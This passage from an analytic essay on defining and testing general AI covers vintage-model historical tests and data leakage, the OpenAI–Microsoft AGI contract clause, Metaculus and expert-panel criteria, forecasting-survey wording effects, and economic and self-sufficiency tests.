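| Modern twin | 75 | 70 |

The twin does 5 points worse at programming than at bookkeeping, which suggests that programming is slightly harder. The vintage model does 30 points worse, and the extra 25 points are an estimate of how much its programming score drops because programming did not exist when its training text was written.

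Part of that disadvantage might come from the language of the primer. Luo and colleagues took everyday HellaSwag questions that needed no modern knowledge and had a model rewrite them in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent. The researchers could translate the primer into 1930 English, but a translator who knows how to program may explain things more clearly than the original did.

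One occupation is not enough to estimate *g*. The researchers could draw others at random from the new job titles that Autor and colleagues found in the census indexes, leaving out those that require physical work. If they drew 20 and the model learned 15 of them as well as human beginners do, that would be good evidence that *g* is below one half, because a model that could learn only half of all such occupations would learn 15 or more about 2 percent of the time. Fourteen successes would be slightly less convincing, because such a model would learn 14 or more about 6 percent of the time.

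Random selection largely removes the hindsight problem that affects the Einstein Test, because nobody picks the occupations for being solvable. Some hindsight remains in the teaching material, because people write primers after earlier workers have found out how to do the job. The first programmers had no such help. The test therefore measures whether a model can enter a new occupation once it is established. This is reasonable to measure, since most people who take up new work do so at that stage, but a definition that included creating new occupations would need a different test.

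### Later facts in old text

A historical test is reliable only if text from after the cutoff is kept out of the training data. Old books often contain newer material, such as a preface added to a later edition, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but their model talkie still has some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version could name the man who was American president in 1936 and several of his laws.

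Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to the way libraries date journals. A catalogue may list every volume under the year the journal began, so their filter for text before 1913 let in later volumes. As a result, the model could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

They also measured how common such leaks are by asking models about 1,744 historical events. The conversational version of talkie gave correct information about 53.3 percent of the events before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of those after it (about nine of 1,025). When an answer also had to include the correct year, the figures fell to 34.5 percent and zero.

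These rates are low, but a model can fail to recall events on request even when they were covered in its training text. Before its conversational training, talkie met the stricter standard for only 2.9 percent of the earlier events, though its training text presumably covered many more. Even a small share of later text can also be a large amount. If one in 10,000 of talkie's 260 billion training tokens came from after 1930, that would be 26 million tokens, or roughly 200 books.

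How much a leak of later text matters depends on what the examiner tests. Knowing who was president in 1936 would hardly help a model learn Fortran, but a single page from a physics textbook could invalidate a test on relativity. For an occupation, the examiner can search the training text for the job's special terms and check whether the model can do any of the work before it takes the course. Outsiders need access to the training text to run that search. At the end of May 2026, the page for talkie on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed three models but no public dataset. Luo and colleagues released both their model and their corpus.

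Modern influence can also enter when developers turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. Levine and colleagues made their first training examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias published before 1931. They then had one version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, grade talkie's answers, and used conversations between talkie and another version of Claude to improve talkie further. The average grade for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this process, an earlier version of talkie answered in the numbered lists typical of websites. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this influence by allowing only answers made of words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of common function words, but a modern model still wrote some of the questions.

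### The shortage of old text

Everything in talkie's corpus was originally on paper, and the software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, entire lines are barely readable. Levine and colleagues estimate that a model trained on such text learns only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on copies that people typed out. Simple automatic corrections raise this to 70 percent. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts, which can give the model knowledge from after its cutoff year. Levine and colleagues are developing their own software to avoid this.

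Even with perfect transcription, too little was written before the chosen year to match the training data of modern models. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, roughly 15 times the trillion that Levine and colleagues hope to reach. Much less historical text is available in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a Polish collection of 3.1 billion words from before 1918. Unless researchers find ways for models to learn much more from each page, they cannot build a vintage model equal to the best systems of 2026.

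Written text is also a poor record of what people knew. The Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor reports, in *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), that the researchers Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious methodological and historical distortions in talkie. For a test of work, gaps in the record matter as much as its prejudices. A dishwasher or machinist in 1930 knew a great deal about the job that was never written down. A person who changed occupations could draw on such experience, which a model lacks.

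A later cutoff would help with the shortage. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists several families of models with different cutoffs, including Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, with one for each year from 1999 to 2024. But the later the cutoff, the less new work has appeared since. If census job titles are a fair guide, only about a sixth of employment in 2026 would be in titles that did not exist in 2010.

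Researchers could also teach the same occupation to models whose training data ends 10, 20 and 40 years before it appeared, and see whether the failure rate rises with the gap. If it rose quickly, a verdict on a 2026 system would be less reliable for work in 2045 than for work in 2030. The models would need training text of similar quantity and quality, or the comparison would mostly measure the growth of publishing.

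### From a training method to the system in use

A vintage model and a system on sale in 2026 are different systems, even if their developers used the same architecture and training procedure. If the vintage model succeeds, that is evidence that the method can produce systems that learn later work. A buyer or regulator usually wants to know about one particular system, and to apply the result they have to assume that what holds for the method also holds for that system.

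If a vintage model succeeds, there is a good argument that a modern system would too. A model that could learn the work of the 1990s from text that stops in 1930 would have covered a 60-year gap with a small corpus and poor scans. A modern system built the same way, with better text and a gap of only 20 years, should learn the jobs of 2045 more easily. But if the vintage model fails, the modern system might still succeed because it was trained on so much more text.

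Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, suggested a variant in 2025 that tests the actual system. An examiner would take a recent discovery that the system should not yet know about and see whether it begins to ask the right questions. The examiner could also use a job that appeared after the system's training ended. No one would have to build a vintage model, but the system's knowledge would be months out of date instead of decades, and few occupations change radically in that time.

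Historical tests would have another problem even with flawless data and a vintage model as capable as the best modern ones. Employers created the jobs of the last century in an economy without such a model. If capable AI had existed in 1930, and Togelius is right about how people respond to machines, people would have moved into whatever work it did badly, and the new occupations would have been different. A historical test samples the new work that arose alongside tractors, typewriters and computers, but the work of 2045 will arise alongside the systems being judged. For those systems, *g* could therefore be well above one half even if it was far below that for every vintage model.

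## Contracts, forecasts and expert panels as criteria

People who write a contract or a forecasting question need a rule that gives an answer by a set date, and nobody has yet measured *g* for any AI system. They usually replace the question of whether a system is general with one that somebody can answer by looking up a fact or holding a vote.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received access to its technology, but only until OpenAI built AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) shows that the contract used the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, comments that such an agreement needs something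 more concrete, and traces how the companies kept changing the terms.

| Version | Condition | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 addition | AI able to earn the maximum profits that investors could claim | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft had approved |
| October 2025 | AGI | OpenAI, then an independent expert panel |
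| April 2026 | None; rights and payments end on fixed dates | Nobody |

The companies added the profit condition, which they called "Sufficient AGI", when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* puts Microsoft's maximum profit at the time at $92 billion, and the report that Willison quotes gives a total of about $100 billion for the earliest investors.

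The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the systems as having to generate the money, which an accountant could check in the books. According to the other two sources, the systems only had to be *able* to generate it. That ability depends on future prices, costs and competitors, so the board would have had to make a forecast, and nobody could have compared it with the actual accounts until years later.

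A condition based on actual profits would have been easy to check, but it would have measured business success. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. Yet a general AI might earn its developer very little if three rivals had equally good systems and competed on price.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025). Under the agreement with Microsoft that OpenAI (2025) announced that month, a panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI by the company. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not the panel verified AGI.

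Anyone told of the panel's decision would have known whether the condition was met, but might not have learned what the system could do, because the announcement did not explain who would appoint the panel or what evidence it would need. A joint statement that OpenAI (2026) published in February added only that the contractual definition and the process had not changed. If the definition was still the charter's, the panel would also have had to decide whether to consider only today's work or include later work. To include later work, its members would have needed a bridging assumption, whether or not they wrote it down.

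The panel could not act until OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI". A statement by OpenAI and Microsoft in February gave no sign that this remark had started the panel's review. OpenAI had a strong reason to start the review eventually, because it paid Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue.

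The contract also required a single date on which the payments would stop. OpenAI had written in March 2025 that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The Decoder called it ironic that so much money still depended on one declaration. If abilities improve gradually, a panel has to pick a point along the way, and two reasonable panels might pick points years apart.

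In April 2026 the companies removed the problem. According to OpenAI (2026), it will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, though other companies can now have one too. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI no longer has to announce AGI. None of the announced terms depends on what AI can do, so the parties can settle them using dates and financial accounts.

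The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, so the new deal doesn't show that the definition was unworkable. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach the existing contract. The clause ended before any panel had to interpret it.

### Wind gauges and drug approvals

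Insurers have had a similar problem with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster such as a hurricane strikes. According to Reuters, vague early agreements led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a hurricane in 2008. Newer bonds tend to depend on easily observed measures, such as wind speed at a particular place. When one drug company buys another, part of the price may likewise depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

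A catastrophe bond tied to a wind gauge can settle a dispute quickly, but if a storm flattens a town and misses the gauge, the insurer gets nothing from the bond despite its losses. A profit threshold for AGI has the same weakness, because AGI could exist without meeting it. Drug approval is more like the expert panel, because people have to weigh evidence. But drug regulators have detailed rules about trials and decades of practice in applying them, and a panel on AGI would have had to develop both.

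AGI may not have disappeared from contracts. In February, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a sale of shares to the public. The parties were still negotiating at the time. According to GeekWire, the later filing blacks out the milestone, so any connection with AGI is speculation. If the report was right, including the share sale as an alternative would have been a sensible precaution, because a public share sale can be verified without a panel. After the deal, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new agreements that end when it reaches AGI, because he expected it to do so soon.

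### Metaculus's two questions

Forecasters can't be scored until someone decides what happened, so the forecasting website Metaculus attaches a list of tests to each of its two main questions about general AI. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises the first list.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a former award for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask questions designed to expose the machine |
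| Knowledge | Score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests everyday knowledge through ambiguous sentences | Score at least 75 percent in every subject and 90 percent on average on a large set of exam questions known as MMLU |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in a programming test called APPS, with one attempt at each |
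| Other | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

Both questions also require one unified system. The wording that Matuschak quotes excludes a collection of specialised programs, and says the system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question.

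These lists turn a claim about general AI into a claim about four tests, which finite evidence can prove without any knowledge of the jobs of 2045. The second question can resolve in any of three ways: someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, its developers credibly state that it could, or a committee decides by majority vote. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts of his choice. So even with an exact list, a developer's statement or two people's votes may decide the answer.

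Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a claim by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that by February 2026 models had met all four of the weaker criteria except the Atari game. But he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, while the criteria require one unified system. A newer model could probably pass all three, but someone would still have to test it on the 1984 Atari game, and no company has much commercial reason to do that.

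In late July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected weakly general AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The first date may depend as much on when somebody will run the tests as on when a system could pass them. The four-year gap is probably partly due to the model car task, since only the second set of criteria requires robotic skill. A system that could do every desk job would fail those criteria if it could not control a pair of robot hands well enough, while a system that met them might still be unable to run a payroll department for a month.

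### A majority of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute settles its question about when AGI will exist by whether most members of its expert panel agree that it does. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when that will happen. The institute defines AGI as AI that does better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it comes, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047.

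The institute could check for a majority on any day with a short survey. The survey would measure agreement, which may come before or after the ability. Panellists who think, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect might vote no for 20 years after a system had met the definition. An impressive product launch might persuade others to vote yes too early. Someone forecasting for 2050 also has to guess who will be on the panel by then.

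Asking many experts can still improve accuracy if their mistakes are independent. If each has a 70 percent chance of judging a system correctly, a majority of five will be right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 51 more than 99 percent of the time. But experts read the same papers and benchmark results. If all 51 assume that success on current tests carries over to new occupations, and it doesn't, the panel will be wrong as often as a single expert.

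### Every task or every occupation

Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, show how much experts' answers depend on wording. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, the two dates already mentioned.

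The forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. It should not have been later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. In about a year, the combined forecast became 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations, although the two questions concern almost the same achievement.

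Part of the difference may come from the order of the questions. Researchers who forecast the automation of all occupations had first considered particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them think of difficult cases. Some may have counted the time employers would take to adopt machines, although they were told to consider only whether automation was feasible. Neither question specified whether it covered only work that exists today, so others may have included future occupations. The answers do not show how much each reason mattered.

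Wording could also sway a panel that votes on whether AGI exists. Its members might vote yes decades earlier if asked about "every task" than if asked about "every occupation". The wording therefore needs testing on several groups of experts before money or legal duties depend on the panel's answer.

### Growth, profit and survival

Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, dismissed OpenAI's talk of an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and suggested that the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10 percent a year. At that rate, output would double in a little over seven years, rather than the roughly 23 it takes at the normal rate of about 3 percent.

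Such growth would be hard to overlook, but confirmation would come well after the event, because statisticians publish their first estimates months after a year ends and revise them for years. Someone would also have to decide whether one year at 10 percent was enough. Nor would the figure show whether AI was the main cause. China's economy grew by close to 10 percent a year for about three decades after 1978 without advanced AI, though the world economy as a whole has never done anything similar.

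Nadella's company, Microsoft, also stood to lose rights if OpenAI declared AGI, so it would have benefited from a test that takes years to pass. Altman, whose company stood to gain from that declaration, thought AGI was close. These interests are a reason to have someone outside both companies set the test.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a much smaller economic test in 2023. An AI system receives $100,000 and has a few months to turn it into $1 million on an online retail platform. It has to find a product, negotiate with manufacturers and sell the goods. People can step in only for formalities such as signing a contract. Suleyman intended the test for "artificial capable intelligence", his term for a stage before AGI.

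This test can be carried out on one system before anybody deploys it widely, and a bank statement gives the result. The weakness is luck. If a system could place fair bets, it could put the whole $100,000 on an outcome that pays ten times the stake and has a 10 percent chance. With ten systems making separate bets of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>,

or about 65 percent. Selling goods is not a fair bet, but fashions and advertising also involve chance, so an examiner should require several successes and check that none came from fraud. Failure would show little about whether a system is as able as people, since very few people could pass. Success would show commercial skill, which is some distance from the ability to do an unfamiliar job in a hospital.

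In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, proposed asking when a population of AI systems could sustain itself without people. The systems would have to do everything their survival required, such as running power stations, mining metals, making chips and repairing the robots that do this work.

Her criterion avoids one difficulty with economic definitions, which is that people may respond to AI by inventing new work for each other, as Togelius expects. This new work would not affect whether machines can keep a power station running. The list of necessary tasks comes from physics and engineering instead of from what employers pay for. The list could still change, because the systems might run out of an ore or face a fault that no engineer has seen.

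Cotra's wording concerns what the systems *could* do, so it may be true while people are still doing all this work. Proving it directly would mean handing over a complete industrial economy for the systems to run without human help, which nobody could do safely. Examiners could test parts of it, perhaps by letting AI systems and robots run a data centre for six months without staff, then a mine, then a chip factory. Failures would show which human skills were still necessary, and steady progress would give some warning before the whole AI population became self-sufficient.

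An AI economy could fail even if every part worked on its own. In 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona with its own farm and miniature ecosystems, for a planned two years. Oxygen fell, mainly because microbes in the rich soil used it up faster than the plants replaced it, and the managers had to pump more in. Testing the plants and soil separately had not prevented this, and an AI economy would have far more parts. The examiner would also have to say how long the economy must last, because a population of AIs with a warehouse of spare chips might run for five years and then collapse.

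### Who certifies a definition

Aguilera Briones proposed a framework in June 2026 for comparing definitions before anyone relies on them. It scores each definition on five criteria and adds an audit covering who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may change the definition later. The scoring excludes contractual triggers, but Aguilera Briones considers the same audit useful for them.

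The audit would find that both companies in the October 2025 agreement had money at stake, that a panel would certify the result, and that the public did not know who would choose its members. The companies could also change the terms by mutual agreement, and they removed the AGI condition after six months. For Metaculus's second question, the audit would probably find less money at stake, but the person who wrote the criteria might also sit on the committee that applies them.

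The framework is meant mainly for what Aguilera Briones calls "definition-takers", such as a government that has no leading AI company and is considering using a foreign definition in its laws. If a company abroad wrote the definition and could revise it, the government's rules might start or stop applying without a decision by its legislature. Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for an institution's ability to publicly challenge, certify and revise such a definition.

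Aguilera Briones, who selected the definitions and did all the scoring alone, calls for other people to apply the framework and compare their scores. Until they do, nobody knows whether two careful readers would rank the definitions in the same order. This uncertainty matters less for the audit, because a reader can often check a factual answer such as who wrote a definition or who profits from it. But even a definition with an independent author and an honest panel may require evidence about future work that an audit cannot supply, because nobody has it.

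### Doing without the term

The remaining option is to stop asking whether a system is AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should replace AGI as the field's main goal with many specific scientific, engineering and social goals, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. If the field needs a single aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

They coin the term "generality debt" for the habit of postponing decisions by promising that a tool will be general. For example, a hospital that buys a "general" assistant may put off deciding whether it needs help with diagnosis, records or staffing, and so may never test whether the assistant does any of these well. They also list eight things researchers mean by generality, including the variety of tasks a system does, the variety of data it handles and its success on unseen data. A system can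 do well on one of these and badly on another.

Replacing AGI with specific claims would make testing much easier. For example, an examiner could settle within months whether a system can prepare the annual accounts of a small company with no more errors than a qualified accountant. Governments could attach rules to the abilities that matter to them, and a contract could name a product, a date or a sum of money.

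Disagreement about a term is not by itself a good reason to abandon it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that people also disagree about privacy and fairness, and they see such disagreement as a useful sign of conflicting values. They object to making a disputed idea the goal of a whole field while people speak as if they agreed about it. Researchers could answer that objection and keep using the term by saying which definition they mean.

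Forecasts would still depend on wording if the questions avoided the term "AGI". AI Impacts asked about tasks and occupations instead, and the forecast dates for the two differed by 69 years.

A list of specific abilities also leaves out any that nobody thought of when it was written. Suppose a government in 2026 lists ten abilities and requires developers to report when a system acquires any of them. If a system in 2031 learns to do an unforeseen eleventh kind of work and puts many people out of a job, its developer would not have to report it. A rule about "general" AI might have covered that system, but only if officials had been willing to act on a judgement they could not prove.
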